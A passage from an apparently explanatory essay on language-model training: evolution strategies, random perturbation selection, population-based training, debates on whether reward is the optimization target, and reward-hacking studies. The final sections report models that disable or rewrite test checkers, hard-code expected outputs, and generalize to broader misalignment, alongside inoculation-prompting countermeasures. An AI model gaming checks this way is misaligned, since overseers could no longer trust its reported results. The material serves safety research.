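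Suppose a model has a million parameters and σ is 0.001, so every perturbation has a length of about 1. Suppose also that moving this far lowers accuracy by 10 points, and that the drop grows with the square of the distance. Offspring accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, depending on how far each perturbation points in the direction of higher accuracy. The average offspring is then 10 points worse than the parent, and the best of 30 is typically 8 points worse. The table compares rules for choosing the next parent, with a step size of α = 0.0005.

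| Next parent | Gain from moving uphill | Loss from distance | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the parent and its best offspring | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best offspring, whatever its score | +2.0 | −10.0 | −8.0 |
| Parent, moved a short way towards the best offspring | +0.19 | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| Parent, moved by the weighted average of 30 | +0.50 | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| Parent, moved by the weighted average of 300 | +0.50 | −0.01 | +0.49 |

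Averaging helps because the useful parts of the perturbations add up. A perturbation that points uphill tends to get a positive weight, and one that points downhill tends to get a negative weight, which reverses it. The remaining parts point in random directions and largely cancel. Compared with a single weighted perturbation, the average of 30 has the same expected uphill movement but only 1/√30, or about 18%, as much irrelevant movement.

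Dailey and colleagues ran the third row's experiment on the language model for 500 iterations. They took the best of 30 perturbations and shrank it to the length of an ordinary update. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average. In a separate test, they drew updates from populations of different sizes at several stages of training. The gain per update rose with population size and levelled off at around 30, as in their mathematical model. Beyond that point, a larger population mainly removes irrelevant movement that already did little harm.

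Smaller perturbations would avoid the paradox but make training worse. With σ reduced from 0.001 to 0.0001 or 0.00025, some offspring did beat the parent, yet the parent improved much more slowly. Accuracy on a finite set of problems jumps up and down even when the parameters change very slightly, and for small perturbations these jumps hide the real slope. Larger ones make the slope stand out, until they become so large that an offspring's reward no longer indicates whether its direction is good. The same 300 directions received correlated scores at different sizes, even where all the large perturbations were worse than the parent, so the useful size lies between these extremes. If jumps in the score have standard deviation σ_ξ and the matrix Q describes the curvature of the reward, the mathematical model gives the best size as

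σ* = (2σ_ξ² / tr[Q²])^(1/4),

where tr[Q²] is the sum of the squared curvatures along the principal directions. Noisier scores call for larger perturbations, and stronger curvature calls for smaller ones.

The analysis by Dailey and colleagues supports describing this as very noisy gradient descent, although they call it a new paradigm of optimization, different from gradient descent. In their model, the expected update points along the gradient, and the rest is noise. For seven billion parameters and 30 offspring, each unit of movement uphill comes with about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions. The update still counts as a gradient step if that noise averages out and does little harm. The paradox is also unsurprising for a method that climbs J_σ. Near the top of a smooth hill, the average height of the surroundings is lower than the height at the centre, but the slope of that average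 still points towards the top.

### Is anything selected?

Rechenberg's rule would never change the parent in these runs, because it keeps the parent until an offspring beats it, and none does. In Demski's model case of selection, the process eventually outputs a candidate that it has tried. A modern evolution strategy instead uses the offspring's scores to estimate the slope around the parent, then moves to a setting that nobody has scored. It can therefore work even when every candidate it scored was worse than the parent, and it counts as steering when judged by which model training produces.

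One can still describe the update as selection within the population, followed by averaging. With Dailey and colleagues' settings of α = 0.0005 and σ = 0.001, the parent moves exactly as far as the population's average parameters would shift if each offspring's weight changed from 1 to 1 + Z_i/2. An offspring scoring one standard deviation above the mean would count one and a half times, and one equally far below would count half. Evolutionary theory describes the effect of selection on an average trait in the same way, as the covariance between the trait and fitness. Unlike in nature, where the fitter organisms survive, only the offspring's average survives here. On the language model, that average performed better than any of the offspring that went into it.

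Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different ways to improve the method. Someone who thinks of it as a search for good offspring would choose a σ that produces some. Dailey and colleagues' experiments show that this choice slows training.

### Irrelevant movement and forgetting

Movement that doesn't affect the training task can still affect the model's other abilities. Over 500 iterations with Dailey and colleagues' settings, the uphill steps add up to a distance of at most 0.25 in parameter space, while the random steps take a seven-billion-parameter model about 171 from its starting point. The estimate of 171 uses the formula for a random walk, which predicted the drift of real models to within a few per cent in work by Hoy and colleagues.

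Abdi and colleagues found the corresponding damage in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they trained on Countdown and tested on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark. With the evolution strategy, accuracy on HellaSwag fell about 10% below its best value, while with GRPO it stayed stable. The decline continued after accuracy on Countdown had levelled off at around 200 iterations, which is consistent with a random walk that continues whether or not the model is still learning. After 500 iterations, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. It had changed most of them, while GRPO had left about 95% practically unchanged.

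These results come from one model, one new task and one old task, with a population of only 30, and a larger population would reduce the drift. Still, they limit how much of forgetting can be explained by whether the data is on-policy. An evolution strategy also scores responses from the current model, or at least from slightly perturbed copies of it, so such responses do not protect old abilities by themselves, and how the update uses them matters too.

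Results from a hybrid method in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Hao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) suggest the same conclusion. Each perturbed copy of a model answers a question without a known solution, and the majority answer counts as correct. A separate student model then learns from these answers by an ordinary gradient step with a KL penalty. When trained on maths, general knowledge and medicine in turn, the student kept more of its earlier gains than models trained with competing methods. The perturbed copies generate the responses, but their perturbations are never added to the student's parameters. The KL penalty may also have helped, so the experiment does not isolate the update as the cause.

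### Guessing thousands of models and keeping the best

RandOpt, a method from *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), is true selection among parameter settings. It makes 5,000 random perturbations of a pretrained model, scores each on 200 training examples, and keeps the best 50. Those 50 models answer each new question separately, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. There is only one round, so no candidate depends on an earlier one's score, and all 5,000 could run at the same time.

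Random guessing cannot train a network from scratch, because good settings are far too rare, but Gan and Isola argue that pretraining surrounds a large model with a "thicket" of useful settings. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the share of perturbed copies that did at least as well as the original on school maths problems rose from 0% at half a billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. Most of the useful perturbations were specialised, and one that improved chemistry, for example, often made another task worse.

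The table compares RandOpt with GRPO and an evolution strategy on a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, with equal computation for training.

| Task | GRPO, one answer | Evolution strategy, one answer | RandOpt, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 68.5% | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 63.5% | 69.9% | 73.7% |
| Programming | 70.8% | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| Classifying chemical reactions | 51.0% | 45.2% | 43.0% |

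RandOpt gets 50 attempts at each question, while the other two get one. When Gan and Isola let the GRPO model vote over 50 of its own answers, it reached about 79% on Countdown, so voting explains much of the gap. Some of the GRPO runs also look weak. On Countdown, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 10% after GRPO, no better than before training, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reached about 50% with GRPO on a Llama model of the same size.

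Gan and Isola also trained two smaller Qwen models to imitate the 50 selected models. These imitators allow a fairer comparison with GRPO because they need only one answer per question. On school maths problems, they scored 74.9% and 84.3%, close to GRPO's 72.1% and 83.2%. Much of the improvement was superficial. In a detailed analysis of the larger model, about 60% of the newly accepted answers had already been right but in the wrong format. A large part of GRPO's gains also came from formatting.

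### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains and asked whether they depended on perturbing the parameters. First they perturbed only one layer of the network, which already gave much of the improvement. Then they left the network unchanged and perturbed its output. Each candidate is now a fixed list of random numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, added to the tokens' output scores (logits) at every step. One candidate might slightly raise the score of "so" relative to "then", whatever the question. The selection and the voting stay the same.

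In the OLMo results, "plain voting" uses 50 ordinary samples from the original model, with no perturbation or selection.

| Task | Original model | Plain voting | Perturbed parameters (5,000 candidates) | Perturbed output scores (1,000 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0% | 49.8% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
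| Programming | 64.3% | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.2% |

The two kinds of perturbation were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task when each had 5,000 candidates and Gan and Isola's original set-up was used. Each was better in three of the remaining six. On competition maths, perturbing the output scores looks far better when each method has only 1,000 candidates (81.3% against 74.7%), but extra candidates nearly close the gap.

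Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains do not require nearby experts in parameter space. Small parameter changes mostly act by shifting the output scores. For changes of the size used in the experiments, a linear approximation of these shifts reproduced about 90% of the changes in the model's preferred token. Thickets of useful settings may well exist near a pretrained model even if a simpler method does equally well, and the language experiments stop at seven billion parameters. Gröger and colleagues likewise trace the thickets to abilities that the base model already has.

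The new method is still selection, but from a much smaller space of candidates. On a strong model, selection adds little. Plain voting, which involves no selection, does as well as either method on Countdown and comes close on most other tasks. Selection helps more when the model is weak and many candidates are unreliable. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, plain voting reached at most 34.3%, and selecting perturbed parameters before voting raised this to 37.4%. However, a higher score after selection can be misleading. On the chemistry task, the candidates selected for this model answered with the most common category 76% of the time and did worse than a program that always gives that answer.

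RandOpt also works in conditions that an evolution strategy moves out of as it improves the model. Many perturbations of a large pretrained model match or beat the original, so guessing can find improvements. In Dailey and colleagues' runs, once the parent had improved, almost all perturbations of about the same size made it worse. At that stage, keeping the best guess no longer helps, but averaging the perturbations still does.

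### Population-based training

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, runs several learners at once. Each has its own parameters and its own hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. Between evaluations, each learner trains on rollouts from its own policy. At intervals, weak learners copy the parameters and hyperparameters of strong ones, and the method then changes the copied hyperparameters at random, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2. This lets the learning rate adapt during training.

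Researchers used the method for systems that played Quake III and StarCraft II at a high level in 2019, but rarely for language models. One of the first systematic tests is Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. Eight copies of a Qwen 3.5 model with four or nine billion parameters trained side by side for 66 to 90 hours each. After every evaluation, a learner compared itself with what the others had achieved with the same amount of computing time. Only learners in the bottom quarter changed anything:

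- If a learner was moderately behind the best, it kept its parameters and changed some hyperparameters at random.
- If it was far behind, it took over the parameters of a strong learner, or of an earlier copy that matched the best one. It then mixed the two sets of hyperparameters and changed some of them.

Xu and colleagues compared this population with eight independent runs on logic puzzles, a mixture of reasoning tasks and two tests of tool use. The population had higher average accuracy on all four. When the researchers chose poor starting hyperparameters for the puzzles, the population kept improving while the independent runs lost their early gains.

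Averaging over eight learners favours a method that replaces failures. Suppose two of eight independent runs collapse to zero and the other six reach 60%, for an average of 45%. Replacing the two failures with copies of successful runs would raise the average to 60%, but no model would be better than the best independent run. The recovery from poor hyperparameters is stronger evidence, because copying runs and changing their settings kept training going where fixed settings failed.

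Population-based training selects among complete training states, which consist of the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the hyperparameters. Between selection steps, policy gradient updates each learner's parameters. The strong learner that others copy did not exist when training began, so this is not a search through a prepared list of models. Unlike the offspring in an evolution strategy, the selected model survives intact and continues training. It also passes on what it has learned, which organisms generally cannot do through their genes.

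When a learner copies another's policy, its later training data also come from that policy. Suppose some learners mostly solve sums by pairing and others by adding one by one, with equal accuracy, so neither approach has an advantage in the validation score. If a learner that adds one by one falls behind for an unrelated reason and copies one that pairs, its next rollouts will mostly contain pairing. Enough copying could remove an approach from the whole population by chance, much as genetic drift does within a single policy. Xu and colleagues replace only learners that are far behind, because too much copying reduces diversity.

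Noisy evaluations are another reason for caution. One of the tool-use tests had only 55 validation tasks. If eight equally good learners each had a 50% chance on every task, the best would score about 19 points above the worst on average, just by luck. A method that always replaced the lowest scorer would therefore often be selecting on chance differences in score.

Another difference is that a parameter setting has a fixed score on a given set of validation tasks, while a hyperparameter such as the learning rate does not. A high learning rate may help a model early in training and ruin it later, so how well it works depends on the parameters it is paired with, and therefore on the training that produced them.

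## Can a model's own behaviour influence what training makes of it?

A model's own behaviour can influence what training makes of it, even if the model does not intend this. Its current responses determine what an update can strengthen, and they can also affect how the trained model behaves on prompts that training never uses. The candidates for selection are output distributions over all prompts. Many of them earn the same reward in training and differ only on prompts outside it, so reward alone does not determine which one training produces.

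### Training as a search for a high-scoring model

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes training as a search through possible parameter settings. The learning algorithm selects between systems by a criterion called the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected reward. The search may find a network that itself runs an optimization, for example by comparing the predicted outcomes of several plans with a goal. That goal is whichever one happened to produce good performance in training, and nobody specifies it directly.

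In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. A policy that heads for doors and a policy that heads for red things get the same score. If later mazes have blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the second policy will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. They compare this to evolution, which favoured organisms that passed on their genes but produced humans who sometimes decide not to have children.

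Their account therefore implies that a trained model will score well in training, but not that it will want reward. It leaves open which of the equally high-scoring models training will produce.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) looks instead at what reward does in a single update. The essay covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO that do not use a model of their environment. It argues against the expectation that very capable agents will mainly seek reward. By a reward seeker, Turner means an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. His argument has five steps:

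1. In a policy-gradient update, reward makes certain actions more or less likely in certain situations. It is a signal for changing the network, and nothing requires the network to represent it as a goal.
2. The change builds on what the network already computes. If a robot earns a reward for putting trash in a bin, its network is probably processing trash and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens whatever led from seeing trash to picking it up.
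3. Early in training, the robot does not act for the sake of reward. Turner sees no more reason to expect this than to expect it to act for the sake of blue walls because it works in a blue room.
4. Selecting models by their reward does not favour reward seekers either. If trash always ends up in the bin when the robot earns a reward, selection favours a robot that wants trash in the bin just as strongly.
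5. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

Turner concludes that an agent's main goals will probably be things that accompanied reward in training, and that reward itself will probably be a secondary goal. He does not rule out agents that mainly seek reward, but sees no strong reason to expect them by default.

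The second step is the weakest. The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022. The gradient changes whichever parameters would make the sampled action more likely, and these need not be the ones that produced it.

People sometimes summarize the argument as "an action never tried is never reinforced", but this comes from the discussion below the essay, where Quintin Pope wrote that training has no gradient towards a response that the agent does not explore. Oliver Sourbut agreed that this is true of simple policy-gradient methods, except for actions that become more likely because the network generalizes from other actions.

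Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, commented that it already contained Turner's basic point and that the remaining disagreement was about words. Turner replied that reward is not a kind of objective. That goes too far for a fixed task, where the usual updates on language models approximately maximise a fixed function. But he is right that we can't infer from this what the trained model aims at. In the maze, both policies have the same score, so which one the agent learns depends on something else, such as whether it first learned to respond to colour or to shape.

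### Exploration, generalization and long training

An agent that explores widely may eventually try something that earns reward without completing the task. Matthew Gray argued in the comments on Turner's essay that the first time an agent considers trying harder to get reward, it will probably get hooked. Sourbut pointed out that much work on reinforcement learning algorithms aims to make agents explore enough, and that some successful systems also plan ahead with a model of their environment, which the essay does not cover. Turner's practical answer is to keep the reward button away from the agent until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

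He also doubts that a single discovery would be enough. If an agent already earns the reward through a simpler habit, training is unlikely to strengthen a new motive.

Generalization is a stronger objection to the summary than to the essay. Because actions share a network's parameters, training can make an untried action more likely, as in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob. But which untried actions become more likely depends on what the network has already learned, so the model's current behaviour still influences the result of training.

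Paul Christiano objects that gradient descent will probably favour reward seekers over long training, because a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world can get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by simply trying to complete the task. Lukas Finnveden added that small but frequent differences between reward and the task would make this more plausible.

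How long this takes depends on the size of the difference in reward. Suppose reward seeking competes with a single alternative, starts with a probability of one in a million and earns 0.001 more. In the two-action example with exact gradients, it would reach 50% after about 14,000 units of training time under the replicator equation and after a billion under the plain gradient. Both times are a thousand times as long as they would be with a difference of 1. Christiano may therefore be right about the long run, but a real run may stop much earlier. Large differences can still matter quickly. This calculation simplifies considerably by treating a motive as a single behaviour with its own logit.

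The answer also depends on the algorithm. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Incentives to change one's own data

A model can also influence its training by changing the world that produces its data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning algorithm would exploit this, a question that work on performative prediction approaches differently. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. Krueger and colleagues call it hidden if the algorithm would not learn that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

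In their first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all randomness from the other in the next round. If both have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round, while the manipulative strategy of predicting just over 0.5 for one gives about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent still learns to predict zero, because each update reduces the error only on the current numbers.

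In the second test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. If the learner cooperates with probability p, its average reward is (p − 1)/2, which is highest when it always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner with REINFORCE on immediate rewards only. The update treats the previous action as given, and the learner almost always ended up defecting, as intended.

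Adding population-based training often changed the result. Many learners then cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent copying. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, which raises its latest reward by 1, so it scores higher than a learner that usually defects. The reward was the same, but selection among parameter settings led learners to respond to an incentive that had stayed hidden under gradient training alone.

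Krueger and colleagues also revealed it without selection, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the better one. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though it counted only immediate rewards. When such a learner switches to defecting, its earlier defections soon reduce its rewards. Its estimate for defecting then falls, and it switches back to cooperating.

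Rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's cooperation benefited another learner, mostly removed the effect. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news service, where the recommendations changed both readers' interests and how often different types of reader returned. In that simulation, a population of 20 learners trained with selection became accurate faster than learners trained without it, but also changed the audience faster and more.

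Reinforcement learning on single maths problems gives a response no credit for its effect on later updates. GRPO's gradient accounts for how the parameters affect the model's current responses, but not for how training on those responses will change the model.

None of this involves intent. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma is a single number and cannot plan. A model that understood its training might also choose its behaviour to affect the outcome.

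### A few bad examples before reinforcement learning

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a setting where they could measure it exactly. A model receives one file with a number puzzle and another with a program that checks the solution, and it can edit both. The training reward is 1 (plus a small reward for correct formatting) if the check passes, so the model can earn it by solving the puzzle, by changing the puzzle or by making the checker accept anything. The researchers separately recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

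Only two of eight released models learned to hack when trained with GRPO. The models that had not learned to hack then went through SFT on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted. After SFT, the models still almost never hacked. But the same GRPO training then had very different results, for example on a Qwen 2.5 model with seven billion parameters.

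| Before reinforcement learning | Hacking afterwards |
|---|---|
| Model as released | Did not learn to hack |
| SFT on solutions that include 1.2% hacks | 96% |
| SFT on the same solutions without the hacks | Close to zero |

The puzzles, the reward and the training method were the same in each case, so the difference came from the model's starting behaviour. The model whose SFT data contained no hacks also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other countermeasure. But starting behaviour does not explain everything, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly ever hacked even after SFT on the contaminated data.

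The starting point also influenced which hack a model learned. The Qwen model in the table almost always disabled the checker. A smaller Qwen model that had discovered hacking through reinforcement learning alone hacked about 60% of the time. It changed the target number to match a sum it could already do, and none of its hacks disabled the checker.

The models' hacking carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, but it took a different form there. The models wrote the expected outputs directly into their programs. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that another AI model judged to be hacks rose from 3% to 38% for the seven-billion-parameter model over both stages of training. For one Qwen3 model, the rate was still 3% after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning. The exact percentages are uncertain because the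 judge agreed with human readers only moderately to substantially.

### The same hack under different instructions

What a model learns from a hack also depends on what the prompt asked for. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and removes it when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) first tested this with SFT, so the training responses were the same with and without the instruction. In one experiment, every training example was a program that passed the given test by hard-coding the answer. The model learned less hacking when the prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on that test. With two of the four instructions tried, it wrote correct programs more often than before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse.

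Instructions that more strongly elicited the behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases that Wichers and colleagues could measure. But small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from agreeing with users' mistakes.

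In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere. This fits the two-action example, where the slope of the supervised loss has size 1 − p. If the instruction raises the probability of a hack from 1% to 90%, the push towards hacking falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

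In on-policy training, the instruction also changes which responses the model samples. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested inoculation with GRPO on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The training set was 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the prompt hinted at possible hacks. Within 24 updates, the model was hacking almost every time. It also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one in which it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour to broadly harmful ones emergent misalignment.

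In other runs, the reward was the same but the prompt described hacking as acceptable. The model learned the same hacking but generalized differently from it, and its average score on ten measures of misalignment was very similar to that of models that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny then tried this without an instruction. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, and rated its own hacks more positively. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55 in four runs) than in runs without documents or inoculation (0.25 to 0.36 in five runs). The documents also made the model hack sooner, so starting closer to the rewarded behaviour cannot fully explain why inoculation works. Jose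 and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and bad behaviour.

GRPO limited how much the models learned from hacking, because the updates almost stopped once every response in a group was a successful hack. A run that started hacking early therefore did not receive more training on hacks than one that started late. Misalignment rose while hacking spread, and in the runs with documents it stayed level afterwards.

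Other results with inoculation are mixed. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also cites an argument by Riché and Warncke that any fixed training prompt can produce part of the effect, because the model ties the behaviour to that prompt. Unrelated instructions worked poorly in Wichers and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that this does not explain the whole effect. Anthropic nevertheless reports using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

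A related method teaches the model a special marker for unwanted behaviour before reinforcement learning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models trained this way became noticeably more misaligned when the evaluators added formatting instructions to their questions, while models trained with inoculation prompting were hardly affected. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation during reinforcement learning nearly eliminated hacking at test time, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. Penalizing detected hacks also reduced hacking, and the model kept improving at the puzzles.
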